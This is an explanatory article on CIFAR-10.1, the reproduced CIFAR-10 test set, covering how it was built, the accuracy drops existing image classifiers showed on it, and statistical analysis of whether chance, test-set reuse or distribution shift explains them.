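# CIFAR-10.1 and the cause of the accuracy drop on new CIFAR-10 test images

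## CIFAR-10 and what a test set is meant to measure

In 2018, four researchers at UC Berkeley and MIT built CIFAR-10.1, a set of about 2,000 small labelled photographs. They made it as similar as they could to the test set of CIFAR-10, one of the most widely used benchmarks in image recognition. They ran image classifiers, which are programs that assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, on both sets. Every classifier they ran scored lower on CIFAR-10.1, by roughly 3 to 15 percentage points. Researchers have disagreed about the reason since.

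*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) reported the experiment, and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) extended it to newer classifiers and a second, larger benchmark. Possible explanations for the accuracy drop range from bad luck to a weakness in the classifiers. Telling them apart requires being clear about what the original images were and what accuracy on them was meant to measure.

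### The images

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton assembled it and named it after its funder, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Classifiers learn from a training set of 50,000 images, and the other 10,000 form the test set. Krizhevsky specifies on the dataset's home page that the test set holds exactly 1,000 randomly selected images per class. Because the selection was random, the original training and test images do not differ systematically.

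All the photographs come from Tiny Images, a much larger collection. For *80 million tiny images* (2008), Torralba, Fergus and Freeman searched seven image search engines for every non-abstract noun in WordNet, a lexical database of English. They downloaded images for eight months and, after discarding blank images and repeats under the same noun, had 79,302,017 images under 75,062 nouns. An image's keyword is the noun used to find it. They shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels because full-size images would not fit on ordinary hardware and because people can still make sense of pictures that small. In a test with fifteen kinds of scene, their volunteers got more than 80% right.

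Keywords are unreliable labels, though. When Torralba and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they found that only about 44% of images beyond the hundredth search result matched the keyword. They also warned that web images have their own biases, since objects tend to be large and centered in the frame.

CIFAR-10 is a cleaned-up portion of this collection. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) describes how the team paid students by the hour to go through every image found under a class name or its narrower terms (such as cargo ship, ocean liner and frigate for ship) and reject those that did not belong. The class name had to be a likely answer to "What is in this picture?", and the image had to look like a photograph and show only one prominent instance of the object. The object could be half hidden or seen from an odd angle if the student could still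 identify it. The team then checked every label and removed duplicates.

These rules leave the students to judge how likely an answer must be and how prominent an object must be. The population behind CIFAR-10 therefore consists of the images that a particular group of students, following a particular instruction sheet, would accept from a particular set of search results. It is defined by that selection process, unlike the registered voters of a country, who exist whether or not anyone polls them.

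Tiny Images, the source of both test sets, is no longer available. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, showed that its keywords included ethnic slurs, which had been used to label photographs, and traced the problem to the wholesale use of WordNet's nouns. The creators withdrew the collection that summer. In a statement reproduced in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), they apologised, explained that the 80 million images were too many and too small for manual inspection to guarantee a clean set, and asked users to delete their copies. As a result, nobody can now draw a third test set from the same source, at least not with the creators' consent, to see which of the first two was atypical.

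### What a test score estimates

Test accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly. Nobody cares about those 10,000 pictures for their own sake. The quantity of interest is population accuracy, the accuracy the classifier would have on endless fresh images from the same distribution. Recht and colleagues work with error rates, which are simply one minus accuracy. Write D for the distribution of labelled images, S for a test set and f for the classifier. Then:

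L_D(f) = the probability that f mislabels an image drawn from D

L_S(f) = the number of images in S that f mislabels, divided by the number of images in S

If the images in S come from D and nobody used S to choose f, testing f on each image is like tossing a weighted coin that lands heads with probability p, the true accuracy of f. The standard error of the score on n images is then √(p(1−p)/n). At 90% accuracy, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about ±0.6 percentage points for a test set of 10,000 images and ±1.3 for one of 2,000.

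The requirement that nobody used S in choosing f is the easiest to break, and it can fail without anyone cheating. Suppose a laboratory trains 100 classifiers, each with a population accuracy of exactly 90%, that make their mistakes independently. On 10,000 test images the standard error is 0.3 points, and the highest of the 100 scores will typically be about two and a half standard errors above the truth, near 90.75%. If the laboratory publishes that score, the figure is three quarters of a point too high even though all 100 measurements were fair, and the same classifier would most likely score about 90% on fresh images. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) makes the same point with a borrowed cartoon about testing jelly beans for a link with acne. If enough colours are tested, one will eventually pass the usual threshold of significance.

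Researchers look at a classifier's score, change the design in the direction that helped, and test again, so each new classifier carries some information about the test images from earlier ones. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman and Hardt, 2019) gives the known worst case for problems with two classes. Someone who sees the scores of k classifiers on n images, and chooses each classifier based on the previous scores, can inflate accuracy by an amount on the order of √(k/n). With the constant set to one, 100 scores on 10,000 images would allow an inflation of ten percentage points. Reuse could therefore, in principle, produce a drop as large as the one Recht and colleagues saw. This is not an estimate of what happened, because honest researchers don't deliberately overfit the test set and CIFAR-10 has ten classes.

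The CIFAR-10 test set had been reused a lot. The split between training and test images had been fixed and public for about a decade, and the images are small enough for groups without much computing power to use. According to Recht and colleagues, CIFAR-10 was the second most common dataset at NIPS 2017, a leading machine learning conference, behind MNIST. Slides for the University of Washington's *CSE 599 Empirical Foundations of Machine Learning* (2021) compare the textbook procedure with common practice. In the textbook procedure, a researcher collects data, splits it into training, validation and test sets, tunes the model on the validation set and computes a final score on the test set. In practice, the researcher downloads an existing split and someone else's model, tunes the model without a separate validation set, and reports the test score.

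The habit also extends across papers. Researchers publish designs that do well on the test set and build on them the next year, while designs that do badly tend to disappear. By 2018, the test set had influenced nearly every good CIFAR-10 classifier to some degree, and nobody knew how far these classifiers' scores overstated their population accuracy.

### Three gaps

The obvious remedy is to test on new images. Ideally, somebody in 2009 would have split the labelled images at random into three parts instead of two and kept one part hidden. Recht and colleagues knew of no such reserve, so they built a new test set, S', by repeating the original steps. No existing classifier can have been influenced by S', but the new images come from a distribution D' that resembles the original distribution D and may not equal it.

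A comparison of the two scores consequently mixes several effects. Recht and colleagues separate them like this:

L_S − L_S' = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D') + (L_D' − L_S')

The equation is trivially true because the two middle quantities cancel, but it is useful because it assigns each possible cause of the accuracy drop to a term. The L's are error rates, so a fall in accuracy makes the left side negative. For example, if a hypothetical classifier mislabels 7% of the original test set and 15% of the new one, the left side is −8 percentage points.

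The **adaptivity gap**, L_S − L_D, is a classifier's error on the original test set minus its population error on the original distribution. Suppose the population error is 8%, so we expect 800 mistakes on 10,000 test images, but the classifier makes only 700. If its designers kept certain settings because those settings happened to get an extra 100 of these particular images right, the one-point difference is adaptive overfitting. Strictly, the gap also includes the luck of the original draw, which would affect even an untuned classifier but seldom exceeds half a point with 10,000 images.

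The **distribution gap**, L_D − L_D', can come from a change in the mix of easy and hard pictures. Suppose a classifier gets 96% of easy pictures right and 56% of hard ones. If hard pictures make up a tenth of the original distribution and a quarter of the new one, population accuracy falls from 92% to 86%. Neither luck nor tuning contributes to this six-point drop.

The **generalization gap**, L_D' − L_S', is only the sampling error of the new test set. At a population error of 14%, we expect 280 mistakes on 2,000 images. The classifier makes 300, so 20 extra mistakes due to chance raise its measured error by one percentage point. Tuning cannot contribute to this gap, because the classifiers were developed without the new images.

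The pieces add up: −1, −6 and −1 make −8. Unfortunately an experimenter sees only the 7 and the 15. A quite different history fits the same two observations:

| Error rates and gaps, in points | Mostly distribution shift | Mostly reuse of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Error on original test set, L_S (observed) | 7 | 7 |
| Population error, original distribution, L_D | 8 | 13 |
| Population error, new distribution, L_D' | 14 | 14 |
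| Error on new test set, L_S' (observed) | 15 | 15 |
| Adaptivity gap | −1 | −6 |
| Distribution gap | −6 | −1 |
| Generalization gap | −1 | −1 |

In the right-hand column, the classifier was never very good, and a decade of tuning had hidden its weakness. In the left-hand column, its published score was nearly accurate and the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to separate the two explanations for a single classifier. They therefore tested many classifiers of different ages, assuming that later ones had been tuned more on the same test set and should show more of the effects of reuse if it were the cause.

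### Two meanings of "sampling artefact"

People who suspect that the drop is not quite real often call it an artefact of sampling. The phrase covers two different claims.

One possibility is that the 2,000 new images were an unlucky draw, which is sampling error. More images reduce this error slowly, since halving the margin takes four times as many. With 200,000 new images instead of 2,000, the margin around the invented classifier's 86% would be about 0.15 points.

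The other claim is that whoever picked the new images picked them differently. This is selection bias, and collecting more images would not reduce it. If the new annotators let through one hard picture in four where the old ones let through one in ten, then 200,000 pictures from the new annotators would still give an accuracy of 86%, only measured more precisely. In a footnote to the 2019 paper, Recht and colleagues write that a sampling process that systematically favours harder images is not an effect of chance, and they count it as part of the distribution gap.

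That breakdown is correct, but people will describe the distribution gap in opposite ways, even if they agree on every number. Some will call it a real shift, because population accuracy differs between the two distributions and no amount of extra data would remove the difference. Others will call it an artefact, because it arose from two sets of annotators with slightly different standards, and nothing about the world's dogs and ships has changed. This disagreement is more likely with CIFAR-10.1 than with most datasets, because the old and new images come from the same collection of search results. The gap can therefore consist of little except differences in how images were picked and filtered.

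It is also unclear which set of images is biased. The original students' choices were not a neutral sample either, so the accuracy gap could arise because the new images are too hard or because the old ones were too easy.

So "real shift or artefact?" has no single answer. Arithmetic can show whether chance could account for the drop. How much of the rest comes from test-set reuse depends on how people arrived at the classifiers, which the images alone cannot show. If the two distributions differ, one can ask which kinds of picture make the difference and whether the selection procedure put them there, but the shift would be real even if it did. The invented classifier that went from 92% to 86% scored 96% on easy pictures and 56% on hard ones throughout, so its overall accuracy fell because the second set had a larger share of hard pictures. Whether to call that drop a failure of robustness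 depends largely on whether 56% on the hard pictures was acceptable in the first place.

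## How the new test set was built

Recht and colleagues tried to select images from Tiny Images the same way the original team had, to keep systematic differences small. They reused the original search words, in the same proportions, and the original written instructions. Two of them then took the roles of the students and researchers who had made CIFAR-10 nine years earlier.

### The procedure of 2009

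Krizhevsky and his team gave each student one class to sort. The students were paid by the hour, so they had no reason to rush. They had to include narrower search terms because a single term yielded only about 3,000 images.

The students worked from a sheet of eight instructions. Some required almost no judgment, such as the rule that only one object could be prominent. The rule against drawings had an exception for fairly photorealistic ones with internal texture. On the dataset's home page, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky also distinguishes automobiles from trucks. Sedans and SUVs count as automobiles, only big trucks count as trucks, and pickup trucks belong to neither class.

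Other instructions leave far more to the student's judgement. Under the sheet's rules, wrongly accepting an image is a worse mistake than wrongly rejecting one, which favours clear, easy pictures. But the sheet also calls for unusual viewpoints and some cluttered backgrounds, which brings in hard ones. A strict student and a lenient one could both follow the sheet and still select different shares of hard pictures.

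To find duplicates, the researchers compared images by L2 distance. Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers (a red, a green and a blue value for each of 32 by 32 pixels), and the distance between images x and y is:

d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₃₀₇₂ − y₃₀₇₂)²)

Exact copies have a distance of zero. The team set its threshold slightly above zero to also catch re-saved copies of the same file.

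Krizhevsky does not report how many students took part, how many images they rejected, or how the team got exactly 6,000 images in each class. Anyone repeating the procedure has the instruction sheet and the accepted images, but no record of the rejected images to show how strictly the students applied the instructions.

### Matching the keywords

Recht and colleagues began by finding the Tiny Images keyword for each of the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. This needed almost no judgement, since every image had an exact copy in Tiny Images. The README, or introductory file, of the team's code repository recommends a machine with at least a terabyte of memory and gives a running time of about 30 hours. It is reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *CIFAR-10.1* (2018), a page in an online catalogue of open-source projects.

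The keywords matter because the mix of images in a class can differ from what its name suggests. The most common airplane keyword is "stealth bomber", which accounts for 0.92% of all the original images, or about one airplane in eleven. "Stealth fighter" is third, while "airplane" accounts for only 0.08% of all the images. About a third of the bird images come from keywords for flightless species such as cassowaries, ostriches and emus. Collecting new airplane images by searching for "airplane" would have produced far fewer stealth bombers, and that alone might have changed a classifier's score. Recht and colleagues give the example of fire trucks, which are mostly red and look quite different from dump trucks.

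The team kept the 25 most common keywords in each class, 250 in total, which cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10. They left out the rest because training does little to make classifiers learn subjects that rarely appear in the training images, and including them could have accidentally made the new test set harder. The original test set does contain such subjects, so the new one deliberately differs here and should, if anything, be easier.

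Leaving out the less common keywords also affected ships more than the other classes. Ship images are spread over many more keywords, and the 25 most common ship keywords cover only about three quarters of them. As a result, ships make up 8% of the first version of the new test set instead of 10%.

Recht and colleagues' published counts show that each chosen keyword's share of the new set is within about 0.05 percentage points of its original share, a difference equal to one image in a set this size. For instance, stealth bombers had an original share of 0.92%, and the new set has 19 of them, which is the closest whole number.

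A few of the keywords look like mistakes. Some cats come from searches for "nougat" and "bedspread", and some automobiles from searches for "gallery" and "door", probably because the same picture turned up in searches for different words. The makers of Tiny Images removed duplicates only within each keyword, so an exact match for a CIFAR-10 image can be a copy filed under the wrong keyword. As a result, the new test set includes two cats from the search results for "nougat", but these keywords are too rare to matter much.

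### Choosing the images

The new images came from the part of Tiny Images that CIFAR-10 had not used. In their 2019 paper, Recht and colleagues explain that another collection would have brought its own biases. Cars, for example, had changed considerably in the decade since the original searches. CIFAR-10 had not used all the images for any of its keywords, so the team could draw more for each one.

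Two of the authors, both graduate students whom the paper calls Author A and Author B, divided the work as the students and researchers had in 2009. Author A did the students' part, using the original instruction sheet and a program built for the task. For each keyword, the program first displayed the images already in CIFAR-10 and then the remaining ones in Tiny Images, from which Author A picked new candidates.

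The sheet was vague, so it was sensible to show Author A the accepted images, which gave a sense of how clear or odd a picture could be and still get in. This departed from the original procedure, in which, as far as Krizhevsky's account goes, the students started from the raw search results with only the sheet to guide them. The accepted images were also those left after the researchers had checked the students' choices. Matching new pictures to them by eye required a judgement about typical difficulty, and nobody measured how well it worked at this stage.

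Author A also stopped earlier than the students, who had to examine every image under a search term. Author A needed only enough candidates per keyword for a final set of 2,000 to 4,000 images. The first round produced about 9,000 candidates, or 36 per keyword on average. When a keyword had more suitable images than that, Author A chose among them.

The team aimed for about 2,000 images because the margin of error at that size was small enough to detect the discrepancies they considered interesting, which were those clearly larger than one percentage point. Some keywords also had few adequate images left, so a larger set would have forced Author A to accept more doubtful ones. The new set is only about 3% of the size of CIFAR-10. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which compares classifiers across many test sets, attributes a limitation to this small size. Researchers usually use CIFAR-10.1 only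 for testing, whereas CIFAR-10.2, a second reproduction, has 12,000 images and a suggested training portion.

Author B then played the role of the original researchers, reviewing all the candidates and removing those that were unclear or that Author B judged to break the instructions. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that some of the criteria are subjective. They do not report how many images Author B removed, which would have been a rough measure of how much two careful people can disagree when following the same instructions.

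After this review, a few keywords no longer had enough images, so Author A looked for more. For "alley cat", Author A had to go through every remaining image with that keyword in Tiny Images, even though the new set needed only about six. CIFAR-10 already included close to 180 alley cats, so few suitable pictures were left, at least for this keyword.

The alley cats are an extreme case of a problem that more careful selection could not have removed. The students in 2009 chose from the full search results, whereas Author A chose from the same results without the 60,000 images that had gone into CIFAR-10 but with every image the students had rejected. If the students tended to pick clearer images, the remaining ones were harder on average, which may have made the new set harder too. The size of this effect depends partly on how many acceptable images the original team left unused, a number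 that Krizhevsky's account does not include.

The annotators also differed. Two of the researchers did the work that hired students had done for CIFAR-10. Unlike the students, they were studying whether classifiers generalize, and they worked almost a decade later, on a different kind of task with a different display. In their 2019 paper, Recht and colleagues list the annotators' background, the time and place, the task format and the pay among the things that can affect human labels. They say the subjective annotation step is probably the main obstacle to making an accurate copy.

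### Removing near-duplicates

The team randomly sampled the right number of images for each keyword from those that passed Author B's review. They then looked for near-duplicates within the sample and between the sample and CIFAR-10's training and test images. A classifier trained on a photograph of a ship will probably recognize a slightly cropped copy, so the copy wouldn't test it on an unseen image.

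To find near-duplicates, a person looked at the ten nearest neighbours of each new image by L2 distance. Recht and colleagues counted two images as near-duplicates if they showed the same object in the same pose, even if the zoom, colour or proportions differed or the object had shifted slightly. Both images could stay if the object had turned or changed its pose. The team also checked neighbours by structural similarity, which compares patterns of brightness and contrast and is less affected than L2 distance by differences such as one copy being darker.

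The researchers replaced each image they removed with another that had the same keyword, then checked again, until no near-duplicates remained. According to the README in Ecosyste.ms, they did this over several rounds, kept a blacklist of rejected images, and occasionally returned to Tiny Images when a keyword had too many near-duplicates.

This inspection was stricter than the numerical threshold used in 2009, so the original test set still contains images that the new rule would have excluded. These images are very easy for classifiers, and leaving them out lowers accuracy on the new set by less than a percentage point. Recht and colleagues had left out rare keywords and kept the set small to avoid hard images. Here they accepted a slightly harder set because they valued a cleaner test of unseen images more than an exact copy of the original team's oversights.

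They ran no classifier on the new images while collecting them. If they had seen scores, they might have discarded images that every classifier got wrong, or kept adjusting the set until the drop looked plausible. The scores would then have influenced the test set, much as test scores had influenced the classifiers over the previous decade. The precaution prevented this, but the selection was not completely blind, since Authors A and B knew the study's purpose and could have guessed which images would be difficult.

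### Versions v4 and v6

The team published two versions of CIFAR-10.1. The procedure described so far produced v4, the first version on which they ran any classifier. The unpublished versions were internal drafts from the checking stage or variants the team did not pursue.

Version v6 corrects the shortage of ships. The team considered the 50 most common keywords in each class and gave every class exactly 200 images. A keyword's quota was its share of the class multiplied by 200, which is rarely a whole number. For example, stealth bombers made up about 9.2% of airplanes, so their quota was 18.4 images. The team rounded the quotas to whole numbers, giving extra images first to the keywords with the largest fractional parts, until the total reached 2,000.

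| | v4 | v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 2,021 | 2,000 |
| Keywords considered per class | 25 | 50 |
| Class balance | Slightly uneven, with 8% ships | Exactly 200 images per class |
| Results in the 2018 paper | Main text | Appendix |

The versions share more than 90% of their images, and classifiers score almost the same on both. The 2019 paper also puts the balanced version in an appendix, so the main accuracy drops in both papers are for v4. Only v4 is guaranteed to have been fixed before the team saw any scores, but those scores could have had little influence on v6, because it overlaps so much with v4 and its quotas follow a mechanical rule.

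The README recommends v6 for new experiments, but TensorFlow's dataset catalogue supplies v4 by default, so researchers who don't specify a version get the one with too few ships. The choice of version makes little difference to accuracy, but it can explain small mismatches between papers that appear to use the same data.

Two papers also give the size of CIFAR-10.1 as 2,031 images, but the correct count is 2,021. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020), which introduces a method for checking whether two datasets come from the same distribution, describes training on 1,000 images and testing on the remaining 1,031. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) adapts the same experiment and gives the same total. The repository and the TensorFlow catalogue both list 2,021 images for v4, and Recht and colleagues once split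 the set into halves of 1,010 and 1,011. The 2,031 figure is probably a slip that later work copied.

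## The accuracy drops, and whether chance explains them

After finalizing the new test set, Recht and colleagues ran 30 existing classifiers on it for their 2018 paper. For the 2019 paper, they left out one of these and added five newer ones, for a total of 34. The simplest classifiers use random features. They compare an image with tens or hundreds of thousands of small patches sampled from other images, and learn only how much weight to give each comparison. The rest are convolutional neural networks, which learn their own small filters and slide them across the image. They range from AlexNet, from 2012, to the best published classifiers of 2018.

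The team wrote its own code only for the random features. For the neural networks, it used code that other researchers had put online, taking trained networks where it could get them and otherwise running the published training commands. It took two widely used designs, VGG and ResNet, from two sources each, written for different software libraries. Both versions of VGG lost a little over eight points, so a bug in one library is unlikely to explain the drop.

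| Classifier | Drop, points | Original accuracy, % | New accuracy, % | New error ÷ original error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment PyramidNet | 2.9 | 98.4 (98.1–98.6) | 95.5 (94.5–96.4) | 2.8 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 4.1 | 97.1 (96.8–97.4) | 93.0 (91.8–94.1) | 2.4 |
| Wide ResNet | 6.2 | 95.9 (95.5–96.3) | 89.7 (88.3–91.0) | 2.5 |
| VGG-15 | 8.1 | 93.0 (92.5–93.5) | 84.9 (83.2–86.4) | 2.2 |
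| cuda-convnet | 11.0 | 88.5 (87.9–89.2) | 77.5 (75.7–79.3) | 2.0 |
| AlexNet | 13.1 | 82.0 (81.2–82.7) | 68.9 (66.8–70.9) | 1.7 |

The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals. The AlexNet row comes from the 2018 paper because the team left that classifier out in 2019. cuda-convnet has the same design but was trained with data augmentation, which adds slightly altered copies of the training images. Cutout is a form of augmentation that blanks out a square of each training image, and AutoAugment searches automatically for useful alterations.

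### Every score fell

The drops ranged from 2.9 points, for AutoAugment PyramidNet, to 15.4 points, for a random-features classifier that went from 83.3% to 67.9%. The abstract of the 2018 paper gives a range of 4 to 10 points for deep learning models, but in the paper's own results cuda-convnet lost 11 points and AlexNet lost 13.

The ranking hardly changed. Of the 34 classifiers in the 2019 paper, 13 kept the same place and none moved by more than four. The only one that moved by four, a network called DARC, fell from 12th to 16th. The classifiers ranked 6th to 16th on the original test set were all within 1.2 points of one another, so small fluctuations could easily reorder them.

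Better classifiers also tended to lose fewer points. A 110-layer ResNet fell from 93.5% on the original images to 85.2% on the new ones, while the Shake-Shake network with Cutout fell from 97.1% to 93.0%, so the gap between them grew from 3.6 points to 7.8. The trend has exceptions. DenseNet started at 95.5% and lost 8.0 points, while a network found by automated search started at 95.4% and lost only 6.6.

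### The fitted line

If we plot each classifier as a point, with its original accuracy on the horizontal axis and its new accuracy on the vertical axis, the points lie close to a straight line. Recht and colleagues fitted this line in 2018:

new accuracy = 1.62 × original accuracy − 65.5

In 2019, with the changed set of classifiers, Recht and colleagues got a slightly steeper one:

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

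The second line predicts 84.5% on the new test set for a classifier that scores 93% on the original. VGG-15 scored 84.9%. The slope means that a classifier one point better on the original images is about 1.7 points better on the new ones, so its drop is about 0.7 points smaller.

The two slopes are compatible. The 2018 paper gives an uncertainty of ±0.04, and the 2019 paper gives a 95% interval of 1.63 to 1.76, obtained by refitting the line to 100,000 resampled versions of the data. The change in the set of classifiers also explains why the 2019 slope is steeper. All five AutoAugment networks lie above the 2018 line at its upper end, so adding them makes the line steeper. Removing AlexNet, which lies above the line at its lower end, also makes it steeper.

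A straight line can only describe the range in which the team had data, roughly 83% to 98% accuracy on the original test set. If the 2019 line is extended downward, it predicts that a classifier with 43% accuracy on the original images would get none of the new ones right, when it would surely get some. A line fits better, and over a wider range, on the probit scale, which converts each accuracy to the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. On this scale, *Accuracy on the Line* reports an R² of 0.995 for 1,060 classifiers tested on CIFAR-10.1, so the original scores account for 99.5% of the variation in the new ones. The classifiers included neural networks and older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests.

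The drops vary with the quality of the classifier and show little scatter beyond that, which is what matters for whether chance explains them. Why the points fall on a line is a separate question. Recht and colleagues also rest much of their case against test-set reuse on the line's slope being greater than one.

### Counting errors instead of points

The best classifiers look less impressive if we compare error rates by ratio. AlexNet's error rate rose from 18.0% to 31.1%, a factor of about 1.7, while AutoAugment PyramidNet's rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, a factor of about 2.8. The ratios are 1.9 for the random-features classifiers and a little above 2 for most ResNets and VGGs. The highest ratio in the 2018 paper is DARC's 3.1.

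The ratios are less certain for good classifiers because they make few mistakes. AutoAugment PyramidNet got only about 160 of the original images and 91 of the new ones wrong. Those counts give its ratio a 95% interval of roughly 2.2 to 3.6, compared with about 1.6 to 1.9 for AlexNet, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two. The trend isn't perfectly smooth, since Shake-Shake with Cutout has a lower ratio than several networks with worse original scores.

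Other teams see similar increases in error with their own networks. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019), which proposes a way of adapting a classifier to each test image, starts from a network with 8.9% error on the original test set and roughly twice that on CIFAR-10.1.

It is legitimate to measure the change either in percentage points or as a ratio of error rates. For choosing between AlexNet and AutoAugment PyramidNet for use on images like the new ones, the accuracies are more useful, and AutoAugment wins by a wider margin than before. The ratio is more useful to someone who has already planned around the published error rate. A person who expected 16 mistakes per thousand images from AutoAugment would get 45, a larger proportional increase than AlexNet's. The claim that better classifiers are more robust to the change of test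 set therefore depends on measuring robustness in percentage points.

### Could an unlucky draw do this?

The simplest explanation for the drop is that the new test set happened to contain too many difficult images. The confidence intervals in the table give a first check on this. They are Clopper-Pearson intervals, which use exact coin-toss probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation.

VGG-15 got about 1,716 of the 2,021 new images right. The lower end of its 95% interval is 83.2%, the population accuracy at which a result of 1,716 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is 86.4%, at which a result of 1,716 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Intervals built this way contain the true value at least 95% of the time. For scores close to 100%, they extend slightly further below the score than above it, because there is more room below.

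In every row of the table, the original and new intervals are far apart. To see how far, we can compare the drop with its standard error, which combines the sampling errors of the two test sets. If the two accuracies are p₁ and p₂, and the numbers of images are n₁ and n₂, then:

standard error of the drop = √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

For VGG-15, this gives:

√(0.930 × 0.070 / 10,000 + 0.849 × 0.151 / 2,021) ≈ 0.00836, or 0.836 points

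8.1 / 0.836 ≈ 9.7 standard errors

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the new test set, which is five times smaller. AutoAugment PyramidNet is the hardest case for anyone who wants to rule out chance, because it had the smallest drop:

√(0.984 × 0.016 / 10,000 + 0.955 × 0.045 / 2,021) ≈ 0.00478, or 0.478 points

2.9 / 0.478 ≈ 6.1 standard errors

On a bell curve, a deviation of six or more standard errors in either direction has a probability of roughly one in a billion. At its original error rate, AutoAugment PyramidNet would have made about 32 mistakes on the new images, give or take 6, but it made about 91. VGG-15 would have made about 141 mistakes but made about 305.

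Chance can still affect the size of the measured drop. The 95% margin for VGG-15 is about 1.6 points, so its population accuracy could plausibly have fallen by anywhere from 6.5 to 9.7 points. A measured drop of one point would have been within that margin, and so weak evidence of a real fall. For AutoAugment PyramidNet, the range is 2.0 to 3.8 points.

The calculation assumes that the original score is a fair measurement, which is doubtful because years of reuse of the test set may have inflated it. If so, part of the drop would be due to adaptive overfitting rather than an unlucky draw of new images, which would not support the chance hypothesis.

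### Thirty classifiers, one set of images

The accuracy drops are not independent of one another, because all the classifiers were tested on the same 2,021 new images. If the draw had included too many half-hidden cats, nearly all the classifiers' accuracy would have fallen at once. So even if one drop has a probability of one in a billion of occurring by chance, we can't multiply that probability across thirty classifiers. Recht and colleagues note that the convolutional networks made many of the same errors, which makes their drops even less independent.

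The evidence against chance is therefore about as strong as the evidence from one good classifier. That is enough, because the standard error for VGG-15 already allows for the possibility that the sample contained unusually many images that are hard for VGG-15. The other classifiers make it less likely that the drop is due to something odd about one network or one piece of code.

Testing the classifiers on the same images also makes comparisons between them more precise than their separate intervals suggest. Suppose two classifiers each score about 85% on the new test set, and there are 100 images that exactly one of them gets right. Only those 100 images can affect the difference between their scores, and the standard error of the difference is about √100 / 2,021, or 0.5 points. If each classifier had its own test set of that size, the standard error would be 1.1 points. This is one reason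 the ranking and the fitted line can be so regular even though the individual new scores have margins of one or two points.

### Training the same classifier again

Training is a second source of chance. A neural network starts from random parameter values and sees the training images in random order, so running the same code twice gives two different classifiers. When Recht and colleagues retrained one of their VGG networks for another experiment, it scored 84.9% on the new test set, compared with 85.3% the first time, a difference of about eight images. The confidence intervals in the table each describe one trained network and do not include this variation.

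*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) measured how much accuracy varies between training runs by training the same small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. The average accuracy on the original test set was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points between runs. The best and worst networks were 1.4 points apart.

Jordan then tested whether the lucky networks were really better. He split the original test set in half and picked the quarter of the networks that did best on the first half. On the second half, these networks were only 0.02 points better than average, so their advantage had come almost entirely from the particular images in the first half.

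The mistakes also behave much like separate coin tosses. For example, 36.2% of the networks got one particular image right and 60.7% got another one right. If the two outcomes were independent, 36.2% × 60.7% = 22.0% of the networks would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.8%. If all the images behaved like this, the standard deviation between runs would be 0.145 points. The actual value was 0.149, and the small excess is a sign of real differences in quality:

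√(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.034 points

Jordan's more exact estimate is 0.033 points. In other words, the population accuracies of these networks hardly differ, even though their test scores do.

A research group that trains several times and publishes the best result can therefore gain a few tenths of a point on the original test set and lose that gain on new images. This could contribute only a little to the drop, since even the best of 60,000 runs would be unlikely to score more than about a point above the average.

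Scores vary more on CIFAR-10.1, because it has fewer images and classifiers get more of them wrong. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) reports that a network trained five times averaged 83.98% on version v6, with a standard deviation of 0.68 points. Combining this and Jordan's 0.15 points for the original test set with VGG-15's standard error raises that error from 0.84 to about 1.09 points. The drop is still more than seven standard errors, and even that understates the evidence against chance, because the combined error counts some of the sampling noise twice.

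Jordan did not test networks on CIFAR-10.1, but trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-V2, the second test set that Recht and colleagues built. The estimated standard deviation of population accuracy across these networks was 0.071 points on ImageNet-V2, 0.034 on the original ImageNet validation images, and 0.257 on a collection of sketches. Real differences between runs therefore seem to grow when the test images are very unlike the training images, but they remained tiny on ImageNet-V2, which is a careful reproduction of the original test set.

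Training noise matters much more for small differences between classifiers. Recht and colleagues point out that adding Cutout to a Shake-Shake network raised its accuracy by only 0.12 points on the original test set but by about 1.5 points on the new one. The first gain is 12 images out of 10,000, well within ordinary variation between runs, and the second is about 30 images out of 2,021. Cutout also helped a Wide ResNet more on the new images, by 2.2 points compared with about one on the original set, so the effect may be real. Confirming it would take several training runs of each network.

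### One curation

The confidence intervals also leave out a third kind of variation, which comes from the choice of annotators. A different pair of graduate students in the roles of Author A and Author B might have applied different standards.

Within a single curation, scores are very stable. For their cross-validation experiment, Recht and colleagues divided the original training images into five groups of 10,000. Each time, they held out one group for testing and trained on the other four together with the original test set. This changed the test images, the training images and the training run all at once, but the results barely moved:

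| Classifier | Five held-out groups, % | New test set, % |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-15 | 93.5–94.0 | 84.9 |
| Wide ResNet | 96.0–96.5 | 89.7 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.2–97.4 | 93.0 |

All five groups came from the 2009 curation, while CIFAR-10.1 came from a separate one. Its 2,021 images allow a good estimate of how much accuracy varies from image to image, but one curation gives no estimate of how much accuracy varies from curation to curation. If careful teams following the same instructions typically produced test sets that differed in difficulty by several points, an eight-point drop would be unremarkable, even though it is nearly ten standard errors by the calculation above.

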